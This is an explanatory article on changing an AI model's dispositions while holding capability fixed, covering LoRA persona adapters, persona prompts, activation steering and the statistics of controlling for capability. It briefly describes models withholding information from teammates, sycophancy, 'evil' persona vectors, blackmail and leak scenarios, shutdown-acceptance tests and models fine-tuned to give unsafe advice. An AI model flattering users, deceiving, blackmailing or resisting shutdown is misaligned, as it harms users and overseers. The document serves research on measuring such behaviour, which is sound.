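# Changing an AI model's dispositions while holding its capability fixed

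## Why change a disposition inside one model instead of comparing different models?

Large language models differ in disposition as well as ability. Some cooperate readily, some take risks, and some tell users what they want to hear. Researchers measure these tendencies with questionnaires, games and staged scenarios, hoping the scores predict how a model will act as an agent, when it carries out a task over many steps with tools or other agents. Comparing scores with conduct across many models can mislead, because the models also differ in ability, which affects both. Some researchers therefore change one tendency in a single model and see whether its conduct changes.

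Two OpenAI models show the difficulty. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which ten copies of one model work as a team for twenty rounds. Each copy starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two open tasks that each need four pieces. A copy loses nothing by passing a piece on, and every copy is told to maximise the whole group's revenue. The more capable model, o3, answered 60% of requests with truthful information, and its teams finished 17% of the tasks possible with perfect play. The weaker o3-mini answered 95% of requests truthfully, and its teams finished 50% of the possible tasks.

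These figures don't clearly show that willingness to help predicts how much a team gets done, because o3 also fell short at something that has little to do with helping. When o3 agents held all the pieces for a task, they submitted it only 45% of the time, compared with 95% for o3-mini agents. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software supplied every requested piece, both models came above 90% of the optimum. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3 fell to 15% and o3-mini to 17%. The models performed similarly in each of these tests despite looking very different in the ordinary game, so the 35-point gap in response rates is hard to read as a plain difference in willingness to help.

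### The terms

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to act in a certain way when it could act otherwise, such as cooperating or taking risks. Many authors call this a "propensity". *Capability* is what a model can do when it tries, as far as tests with right answers show. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the contrast as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

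Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a formal difference. More capability only ever helps on a task, so the chance of success rises steadily with it. A disposition can hurt by excess as well as by deficiency. Offered $10 for certain, $30 with a chance of one half, or $500 with a chance of 1%, an over-cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one the $500, while the middle option has the highest expected value. They therefore model success as a product of two S-shaped curves, one that rises at the lower edge of an ideal band and one that falls at the upper edge:

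P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the model's disposition, b₁ and b₂ are the edges of the band, a sets how steep the edges are, σ is the logistic function and A scales the peak to 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the standard capability model. When b₂ is finite, success rises and then falls as θ increases, so the linear correlation between a disposition and success can be near zero even when the disposition matters a lot.

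A *disposition score* is the number a test gives for a disposition. The test can be a questionnaire, a game, a judge's rating or an internal measurement. *Downstream behaviour* is what the model does in a task other than the one that produced the score. By that definition, the o3 case is only an illustration, because response rate and output come from the same game and are partly linked by its design.

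*Incremental validity* is how much a score improves prediction once capability is already known. In a linear regression the usual measure is the gain in explained variance:

ΔR² = R²(capability test and disposition score) − R²(capability test alone)

Write Y for the behaviour, T for the capability test, S for the disposition score and r for the correlation between two of them. The gain is then

ΔR² = (r_YS − r_YT · r_ST)² / (1 − r_ST²)

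The term in brackets is the correlation between score and behaviour minus the part accounted for by the capability test. If it is zero, the score adds nothing to the capability test's prediction of behaviour, however well the score correlates with behaviour by itself.

Adding disposition ratings to ability ratings tends to improve predictions of a model's success only modestly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of 360 questions a given model would get right, first from ratings of 18 abilities that each question demands, then with an added rating of how strongly the question encourages a model to make claims beyond its knowledge. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a success above a failure (0.5 is guessing). The extra rating raised the average AUROC by about 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 for models under a neutral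 prompt. On six existing benchmarks not designed around dispositions, a set of disposition ratings added 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark left out of its training, and 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the benchmark was included. These comparisons run across questions, one model at a time, so they don't show whether a disposition score helps distinguish between models once capability is known.

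### How far disposition scores follow capability

Whether that second question is hard depends on how strongly the scores track capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad check of this in *Safetywashing*. They took twelve capability benchmarks, extracted the single dimension along which models differ most (about 71% of the variance among chat models), and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and models' scores on a range of safety benchmarks.

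About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. On tests of disposition, more capable models did worse. The correlation was −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user prefers, and −0.50 for ethical conduct in the MACHIAVELLI text adventures. Ren and colleagues count these as low correlations because a developer cannot raise such a score just by training a bigger model. That is fair for their purpose, which was to catch capability gains presented as safety gains. For prediction, though, a negative correlation links a score to capability just as much as a positive one of the same size.

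Later studies have found different patterns. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to acceptance of shutdown, and found that a single general factor explained 60% of the variance. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, this factor correlated with capability at 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variation in what looks like a general tendency to behave well. In *PropensityBench* (2025), safety and general quality, as measured by users' votes, correlated at only about 0.10.

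In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that capability, measured by a composite of two knowledge tests, correlated positively with success on 40 multi-turn retail tasks (+0.60) and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When they enlarged the panel from 21 models to 40, the negative correlation shrank to −0.16, though the interval around the change still included zero. They also warn about small panels. Two of their safety scores seemed to trade off across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was near zero across 18 (+0.02). A quarter of randomly drawn sets of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

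The relationship between cooperation and capability is also unclear. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) links stronger reasoning with less cooperation in public goods games, where each player gains by withholding a contribution but the group gains if everyone contributes. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas of this sort whether or not they reason first. In the information-sharing game, team output barely correlated with capability across the eight models (0.16), but eight is too few to show much either way. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new disposition score is independent of capability, or predict whether more capable models will score higher or lower.

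The largest body of evidence on agents' conduct has the same problem. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues gathered 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of agents at work) from 21 public benchmarks. The trajectories cover 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). After filtering and sampling, the researchers analysed 27,803 of them. A language model labelled every step by type of action, such as planning or analysing, and a dictionary program counted words of different kinds. Together these gave 318 candidate features.

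They removed the average effect of task and harness from each feature. They then kept only the features that were stable for a model within a task, carried over from one task to another, and differed enough between models. Factor analysis reduced the 79 remaining features to six traits. One of them, "planful", describes a model that announces its next move at nearly every turn and returns to its plan whenever it has checked a result or made a choice.

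Planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38 and with release date at 0.42. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but their data do not establish that. Newer models are also more capable, and a more capable model may both plan more visibly and succeed more often without the planning causing the success. The correlation with success does not control for capability, and release date would be a crude stand-in for it. The study convincingly shows that models differ in stable ways when they act, but not how much those differences help predict success beyond what capability already predicts.

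The same models also filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire, and their answers correlated only weakly with their behaviour. The average absolute correlation between the six traits and the five questionnaire scales was 0.11, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Planfulness and self-reported conscientiousness, which should be related, correlated at 0.12. In people, self-reports and matching behaviour correlate at around 0.30. When correlations are this low, even a small effect of capability on both measures could account for most of an apparent relationship.

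### Why adding capability to a regression falls short

The usual remedy is to add a capability test to the regression and check whether the disposition score still predicts the outcome. Wang and colleagues did this with three agent-safety benchmarks and found no detectable link between the scores and task success after controlling for capability; the largest partial correlation had a magnitude of 0.23. But with 19 or 20 models, their study could reliably have detected only a correlation of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a real and useful link.

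A positive result from comparing different models would be no more trustworthy. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why, using simulated data on ice cream and drowning. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more of them die in swimming pools, so over 120 days the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that reflects what it is meant to measure rather than error. The ratings capture only part of the temperature, and ice cream sales, which also depend on temperature, reflect some of what the ratings miss. In 10,000 repetitions, this false correlation was statistically significant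 92% of the time.

A capability test can fail in the same way. Suppose that agent behaviour depends only on true capability, with a correlation of 0.7, and that a disposition score correlates at 0.6 with true capability and has no other connection with behaviour. Score and behaviour then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, all of it through capability. Let the capability test have a reliability of 0.7. Its correlation with true capability is the square root of that, 0.837, which weakens its other correlations in proportion:

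- capability test and behaviour: 0.7 × 0.837 = 0.586
- capability test and disposition score: 0.6 × 0.837 = 0.502

Controlling for the test removes 0.586 × 0.502 = 0.294 of the 0.42 and leaves 0.126. Dividing by √((1 − 0.586²)(1 − 0.502²)) = 0.701 gives a partial correlation of 0.18. By the formula above, the score appears to add 0.126² / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.021, or about 2% of the variance, to the 34% that the test explains, although the true gain is zero. The spurious partial correlation would be 0.07 with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.27 with a reliability of 0.5.

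Adding more models makes this problem worse. If the models in the example were independent draws, a panel of 20 would show a significant false effect about 11% of the time, a panel of 80 about 35% and a panel of 300 nearly 90%, while a correctly calibrated test would do so 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni found across a wide range of conditions that larger samples make measurement error more likely to produce a significant false effect.

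A reliability of 0.7 is plausible for a capability test. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks, which is also the reliability of each benchmark if they all measure one common ability equally well and their errors are unrelated. Part of the error comes from how questions are presented. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, of the questions the median model had failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it could answer 64% correctly under at least one rewording and 28% under most rewordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a finding that reordering the answer choices can move a model by up to eight places on the leaderboard of MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

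Much of this error averages out over several benchmarks. On the same assumptions, a composite of twelve would have a reliability of about 0.96, and the false partial correlation in the example would drop to 0.03. Researchers who control for capability should not rely on a single test. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend going further and using structural equation models, which estimate the error in each measure and allow for it. Where only one measure exists, they recommend rerunning the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities.

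Neither step helps if the benchmarks leave out an ability the behaviour needs. The composite that Wang and colleagues used covers static knowledge but, as they acknowledge, not planning or tool use. A disposition score that happened to track planning ability would therefore still seem to predict something beyond capability. Controlling for capability can also hide a real effect of disposition. A very diffident model may withhold answers it knows, so its capability score partly reflects its disposition.

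### One base model, several variants

An experiment avoids much of this. Researchers start from one *base model* and make several *variants* of it, turning the disposition up or down by further training, by an instruction to adopt a character, or by directly changing the model's internal activations. Each variant takes the same disposition test, then does the same downstream task. If the variants remain equally capable, differences in capability can't explain why disposition scores and task behaviour change together, and researchers don't have to correct for those differences afterwards with an imperfect test.

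Ren and colleagues give a small example of this advantage. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It averages the squared gaps between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across different chat models, the score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, which makes it nearly useless for comparing their calibration. The score may isolate calibration well when researchers apply several calibration techniques to the same model, because accuracy then has much less room to vary.

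## How is a disposition changed inside one model?

Further training, an instruction to adopt a character (a *persona prompt*) and a direct change to the activations (*steering*) each act at a different point in how a model writes.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model that several of these studies use). Each layer adds its result to the list, and the values at any point are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats the process. The layers' computations depend on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Further training changes the weights, a persona prompt changes the input text, and steering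 changes the activations.

### Training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example texts, adjusting its weights so that each token in an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. To make a model more agreeable this way, researchers need only a collection of agreeable replies.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs pairs of replies to the same prompt x: a chosen reply y⁺ that shows the trait and a rejected reply y⁻ that doesn't. Training then reduces this quantity:

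loss = −log σ( k · [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability the unaltered model gives to it, σ is the logistic function and k is a constant, often 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 5 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 5, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so if they differ in the trait and little else, the model learns mostly the trait.

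In either kind of training, researchers usually freeze the original weights and train an *adapter*, most often LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapter has two matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The variant uses W + ΔW, where ΔW is the product BA times a constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a typical square matrix has d = 4,096 and so 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank r = 64 for that matrix has 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% as many. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

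*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build adapters for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has one adapter to amplify it and one to suppress it. The method, a modified version of the pipeline in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), runs as follows.

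1. The researchers write a *constitution*, a short description of the character in the first person. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten statements for each of eleven characters, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant. Baines and colleagues used plainer definitions: the assistant resembles someone high in the target trait, does not resemble someone low in it, and does not vary on the other four.
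2. A *teacher*, a separate and larger model named GLM-4.5-Air, answers a set of prompts in character. Some prompts are general and others give the trait a chance to show. For conscientiousness, one of them asks how to stop missing deadlines at work.
3. The model in training learns by DPO to prefer the replies that show the trait.
4. The model then writes about itself in its new character, and supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforces the change. In the original pipeline, each model wrote 10,000 answers to ten prompts, one of which asked for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.

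Baines and colleagues' main change to the original pipeline was to have the teacher write both the chosen and the rejected replies. Originally, the model in training wrote the rejected reply, so the two replies differed in author as well as in the trait, and DPO could teach the teacher's general style along with the trait. This matters in a within-model study because any such difference in style would change along with the disposition. They report that having the teacher write both replies reduced unwanted changes in other traits and helped amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions. The choice of teacher mattered less, as the adapters behaved essentially the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GLM-4.5-Air.

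The self-reflection stage makes the trait harder to dislodge. Maiya and colleagues had the unaltered model answer a prompt, then asked a trained variant to "tell me more", so it had to continue from a reply in the old style. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters had written the continuation. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This robustness is useful because an agent often has to continue from text that someone else wrote.

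#### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

One training run can supply a whole range of doses, because researchers can multiply the adapter's change by a number s before adding it:

W′ = W + s · ΔW

Setting the adapter's scaling factor s to 0 gives the base model, 1 applies the adapter as trained, 0.5 applies half the change, and −1 inverts it. Baines and colleagues tested six models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters and found that the target trait largely rose and fell with s. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model they tested most fully, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, but all of them also changed other traits.

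Equal steps in s can change a disposition by unequal amounts. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed a trait, from −4 to 4. The unaltered Llama already scored about 2 for openness, so an amplifier could raise its score by at most about 2 points, while a suppressor could lower it by about 6. Behaviour can also change abruptly. To test the method's limits, Baines and colleagues trained adapters for a model whose training data stop before 1930, and asked it how to resist going back to a distracting habit. Without an adapter, it recommended finding a strong counter-attraction and gave several examples. With the conscientiousness suppressor, it rambled about how much it disliked interruption at s = 1.5, and answered only "by not going back" at s = 2.

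Inversion works well enough to serve as a check on the adapters. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, writes increasingly frustrated replies when given an unsolvable puzzle. Baines and colleagues found that the inverted neuroticism amplifier changed this frustration about as much as the ordinary suppressor did, and that the inverted suppressor resembled the amplifier. The changes made by amplifiers and suppressors of the same trait also point in roughly opposite directions when written as vectors.

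To combine traits, researchers add the changes together:

W′ = W + s₁ · ΔW₁ + s₂ · ΔW₂

When Llama had both a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier in place, its score on each of those traits was close to what the matching adapter produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Sun, Baek and Kim had earlier done similar arithmetic in *Personality Vector*, subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and merging the difference back in. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method gave weaker control when all five traits were merged at once. Baines and colleagues combined five adapters and kept general knowledge mostly intact up to a total scale of about 2, but that finding is about ability and doesn't show how cleanly five traits combine.

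Researchers can also try to control the strength of a disposition through the number of training steps. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* when giving open models emotions and personality traits. More steps of supervised fine-tuning strengthened an emotion fairly smoothly, while more steps of DPO had unpredictable effects and made the text worse. DPO worked much better in the character-training pipeline, perhaps because Maiya and colleagues added two loss terms to keep training stable, or because their data suited it better. Scaling a finished adapter is more convenient than changing the number of steps because it needs no further training.

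The simplest untreated comparison is the base model, at s = 0. But training changes more than a variant's disposition; the variant also picks up other traits, such as the teacher's vocabulary and a habit of writing about itself. Baines and colleagues therefore trained a control adapter through the same pipeline, with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This control shows how much of a change comes from the training procedure, and it had noticeable effects of its own.

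### Prompts

A persona prompt normally goes in the system message, the block of instructions before the conversation, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several ways to write one. The shortest names the emotion or trait to express. A longer version adds examples of text that expresses it, and another turns such examples into a one-paragraph description.

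GPT-4o labeled the emotion in each open-ended reply, and a prompt or method succeeded when the label matched the requested emotion. On Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt with a plain instruction succeeded 75% of the time, and a prompt that also included examples succeeded 85% of the time. No training or steering method matched the prompt with examples without badly damaging the text.

Prompts are better at inducing a disposition than at controlling its strength. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried to vary the intensity of emotions by adding words such as "slightly" or "intensely". Moving from medium to high intensity raised the success rate by only about three points, from 74.6% to 77.5% with a plain instruction and from 84.6% to 87.3% with examples. This measure registers whether an emotion is recognisable and can miss how strong it is, and the added words did reliably change the perceived tone. But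 the same limit appeared with extraversion. On a test that rates answers to everyday situations from 1 to 5, prompts with examples pushed nearly every answer to the extreme. Such prompts produce clear high and low levels with little in between, so researchers can't easily tell whether behaviour changes in proportion to the disposition.

The natural control is the same task without a persona prompt. But any added instruction gives the model one more thing to attend to, so a fairer comparison would also include a prompt of similar length and form that is unrelated to the trait. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that models with an assigned character met exact constraints on their replies less often than the same models without one.

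#### How a persona fades

The main weakness of a persona prompt for studying agents is that its effect can wear off. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A likely reason is that the prompt makes up less of the text as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on what the model writes next.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed this over more than 100 rounds of dialogue. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary user requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each cut, which let them measure the effect of length without generating a new conversation for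 every question.

The models stayed in character less and less as the dialogues went on, and their Big Five scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. Even the longest dialogues fitted well within each model's context window, so a lack of space doesn't explain the decline. The decline was steeper when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. An agent's work is much more like the task dialogues, so a variant made by prompting may show the disposition strongly when it fills in the questionnaire but only weakly by the end of the job. If its behaviour then resembles the base model's, the disposition score may have failed to predict behaviour, or the disposition may have faded during the job.

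Baines and colleagues compared how long the effects of different methods last. They lowered openness in Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt, an adapter or *activation capping*, then judged the replies over conversations of 15 turns. With the system prompt, openness fell at first but drifted back to the base model's level. With the adapter or capping, it stayed low throughout. Activation capping limits how far activations can move along a chosen direction, whereas steering adds a set amount whether or not they have moved. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used capping in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models from slipping out of their usual assistant role.

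That is good evidence that the prompt's effect faded and the adapter's did not, at least over 15 turns. It is weaker evidence about the methods in general, because the test covered one trait in one small model, with two runs of 10 conversations for each method. Baines and colleagues also did not match the prompt and adapter for strength, so a stronger prompt might have lasted longer. Many agent tasks take far more than 15 steps.

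An unaltered model can also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that many lost their default assistant manner, some almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Researchers should therefore compare a variant with the base model at the same point in the task. Condensing the earlier part of the session, as coding agents do to save space, did not reliably undo the drift. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored the assistant manner in all the models, and restating the instructions worked about as well. Repeating a persona prompt at intervals might likewise keep a variant in character, but it would interrupt the task.

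### Steering

Activation steering also starts from contrasting replies, but uses them to find a direction in the model's activations. The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Write some instructions that bring out the trait, others that suppress it, and a set of questions on which the trait would show.
2. Have the model answer every question under both kinds of instruction.
3. Record the activations at a given layer, averaged over all the tokens of each reply.
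4. Subtract the average for the replies without the trait from the average for the replies with it. The result is the steering vector, v.
5. Remove the instructions, give the model a new task and add a multiple of v at that layer for every token it writes:

a′ = a + β · v

Here a is the original activation, a′ the altered one and β the dose. Suppose an activation had two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) when the trait is present and (1, 1) when it is absent. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0), so β = 0.5 adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The same method applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets of replies share, such as the topic of the questions.

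Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). A researcher supplies only a trait's name and a plain-language description, and the software generates the contrasting prompts. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the pipeline uses five pairs of instructions and 20 questions, which gives 200 replies. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts, but also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They checked each vector by adding it to the model. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

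Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a similar method to find a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. A language model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, and the researchers combined each dilemma with five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. Another model rated every reply for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of replies only if the one given under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. This removed replies that didn't follow the instructions, which would otherwise blur the difference between the two sets.

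A persona vector can also measure a disposition. Projecting a reply's activations onto v gives a number that is higher when the activations lie further in the trait's direction. Chen and colleagues found that this projection changed with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, even before the model began its reply. Shifts along the vector also correlated with the personality changes that fine-tuning caused. Researchers can therefore use the projection to compare variants made by different methods, but it isn't independent evidence that steering worked, because adding v automatically raises the projection onto v.

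The method fails if the model won't display the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write the examples. They took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. Its replies then scored up to 62 out of 100 for evil, though the scores varied greatly between replies.

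#### Why the dose needs calibrating

The same value of β can be a much larger or smaller push in one study than in another, because studies scale their vectors differently. Sun and Zhang used the unscaled difference between the average activations for altruistic and non-altruistic replies, so β = 1 shifts the activations by that full difference and β = 3 by three times as much. Banayeeanzade and colleagues first scaled their vectors to a length of 1, so their β is the distance the activations move, in the model's own units.

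The usable range also depends on how many layers are steered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that β values between about 1 and 8 worked when they steered a few layers. When they steered every layer, they had to keep β between about 0.2 and 0.8, and even that damaged the text. In one of their tests on all layers, raising β from 0.55 to 0.80 increased the share of replies with the intended emotion from 73% to 92%, but fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Sun and Zhang found that at high doses, replies became repetitive, switched between English and Chinese, and sometimes gave reasons that didn't match their final choice. A change in behaviour at such a dose could come from damage to the model and have little to do with the trait.

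Bhandari and colleagues tried increasing doses and used the highest one at which average fluency stayed at 3.5 out of 5 or above in both directions. They also checked the sign of each vector with prompts already labelled as high or low in the trait, since a vector meant to increase a trait may reduce it. The fluency limit keeps the text readable, but separate tests are needed to show that the model's abilities are intact.

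Choosing which layer to steer also takes work. Zeng and colleagues got their best results most often at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions took their final form at one particular layer, mostly through three small components called attention heads. Steering only those three heads produced the trait with less damage to the text than steering the whole layer. Researchers who don't know which components matter usually try several layers and steering strengths. A full search took Zeng and colleagues between 10 and 13 hours per trait on a single powerful processor, unless they restricted the length of the replies.

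#### Why pushing towards a trait often works better

A negative β often reduces a trait less reliably than a positive β increases it. Sun and Zhang found that steering towards altruism made the model more generous, while steering away from it had weak and irregular effects. They note that Chen and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with other traits.

One explanation is that the model has little of the trait to lose. In Sun and Zhang's tests, replies without special instructions already looked much like replies under selfish instructions. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues could effectively subtract a trait that fine-tuning had added, although doing so made the model less capable. Another possibility is that selfishness has its own direction inside the model rather than being the opposite of altruism. Moving backwards along the altruism vector would then produce no clear disposition.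 Researchers could test this by building a separate vector for selfishness and comparing it with the reversed altruism vector.

This asymmetry complicates research on agents, because the traits that interest researchers most are often ones a model already has. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models at steering strengths (β) from 0 to 2.5, and had a language model rate the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. All nine of the traits they chose for agents, including collaborative, resourceful and ethical, were natural in both models. At the maximum strength, these traits rose by an average of 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other, while exaggeration, flattery and invention rose far more. To produce a wide range of collaborativeness, researchers would have to push it down, which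 is the less dependable direction for steering, or use a vector for an opposing trait. The models only answered single questions about what they would do, so a high score shows that they describe themselves as collaborative but doesn't establish how they would act.

Izawa and colleagues found that text became incoherent at lower steering strengths when they amplified extreme traits, such as evil or helplessness, than when they suppressed them. The steering direction that changes behaviour most can therefore also be the first to damage the text as strength increases.

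Researchers can scale, subtract and add steering vectors, as they can adapters. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits in *PERSONA*. Adding two vectors can weaken the effect of one or both, however. Zeng and colleagues took vectors for 19 general traits and added each of the 171 possible pairs to Qwen3-8B. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one overpowered the other in 67, and both weakened considerably in 40. These tests used the maximum dose for both vectors at the same layer, and lower doses might combine better.

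The untreated comparison is the same model with β = 0. It measures the total effect of steering but not how much of that effect depends on the direction of v, since adding a large vector in any direction may disturb a model. To separate the effects of a disposition from those of general interference, a study needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length as v, or one computed after shuffling the labels on the replies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run these controls.

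### The methods side by side

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A persona prompt works on almost any model, including commercial models with private weights. Steering and scaling an adapter both require the weights and control over the software that runs them, so the training and steering experiments described here all used open models. A clean comparison also requires a new conversation, because if the manipulation is removed halfway through a long task, the model's earlier replies remain and can keep influencing it.

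| | Training an adapter | Persona prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Small set of added weights | Text in the system message | Activations at one or more layers |
| **Reversibility** | Complete once the adapter is off | Complete in a new conversation | Complete at β = 0 |
| **Dose control** | Fine, through the scale s or the number of training steps | Coarse, through wording and examples | Fine, within a narrow range that varies by model, trait and layer |
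| **Access needed** | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Ability to give instructions | Weights and control of the running model |
| **Persistence over long tasks** | Stable over 15 turns in one small test | Often fades, sometimes within eight rounds; reminders may help | Acts on every token; the related method of capping was stable over 15 turns |

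## What does a within-model study estimate?

Once every variant has a disposition score and a result on the downstream task, researchers can estimate how much the dose changes the score, how much it changes the behaviour, and how well the score predicts the behaviour across variants. A strong manipulation can make all three values large, but a large value for one doesn't guarantee large values for the others.

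### Dose, score and behaviour

The effect of the dose on the score is the easiest to estimate. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network that changes a model's activations to make it express a described trait. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 100 at several strengths of this change. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and used it to find the strength needed for any score. In Qwen3-8B, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making up facts. When they targeted sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on new questions, the average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Even with this much control over the score, researchers don't know whether a model set to 80 will give in more often during a negotiation than one set to 40.

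A researcher can estimate the effect of the dose on behaviour without a disposition score. If a persona prompt raises a model's cooperation rate from 60% to 65%, that result is useful to anyone thinking of using the prompt, whatever the model scores on a questionnaire. But the result is about the prompt, and doesn't show that a test of cooperativeness would have predicted the change.

To be useful, disposition tests must predict downstream behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, under many training settings. They measured how often each variant gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others. Here the rate on the training topic stands in for a disposition score and the rate on another topic for downstream behaviour, though the two measures are much more alike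 than a questionnaire and an agent's task.

They compared the rates on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100% (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). For medicine and do-it-yourself advice, variants of all five models fell close to a single straight line (R² = 0.97). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved variants along the line. These settings changed the dose, and therefore both rates, but had little effect on the relationship between them.

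The correlation between score and behaviour is less stable than the line, because it depends on the range of doses the researchers choose. Suppose each extra point of score adds half a point of cooperation, and cooperation also varies between variants for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If equal numbers of variants score 10 points below the base model, the same as it, and 10 points above it, the correlation is 0.63. If the gaps are 20 points instead, the correlation rises to 0.85, although each point of score has the same effect on cooperation. Comparing such a correlation with one from a panel of unaltered models is therefore misleading.

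### The regression and the ratio

The slope is a better summary, and a regression can estimate it from variants of several base models at once:

Y = α(model) + βD + error

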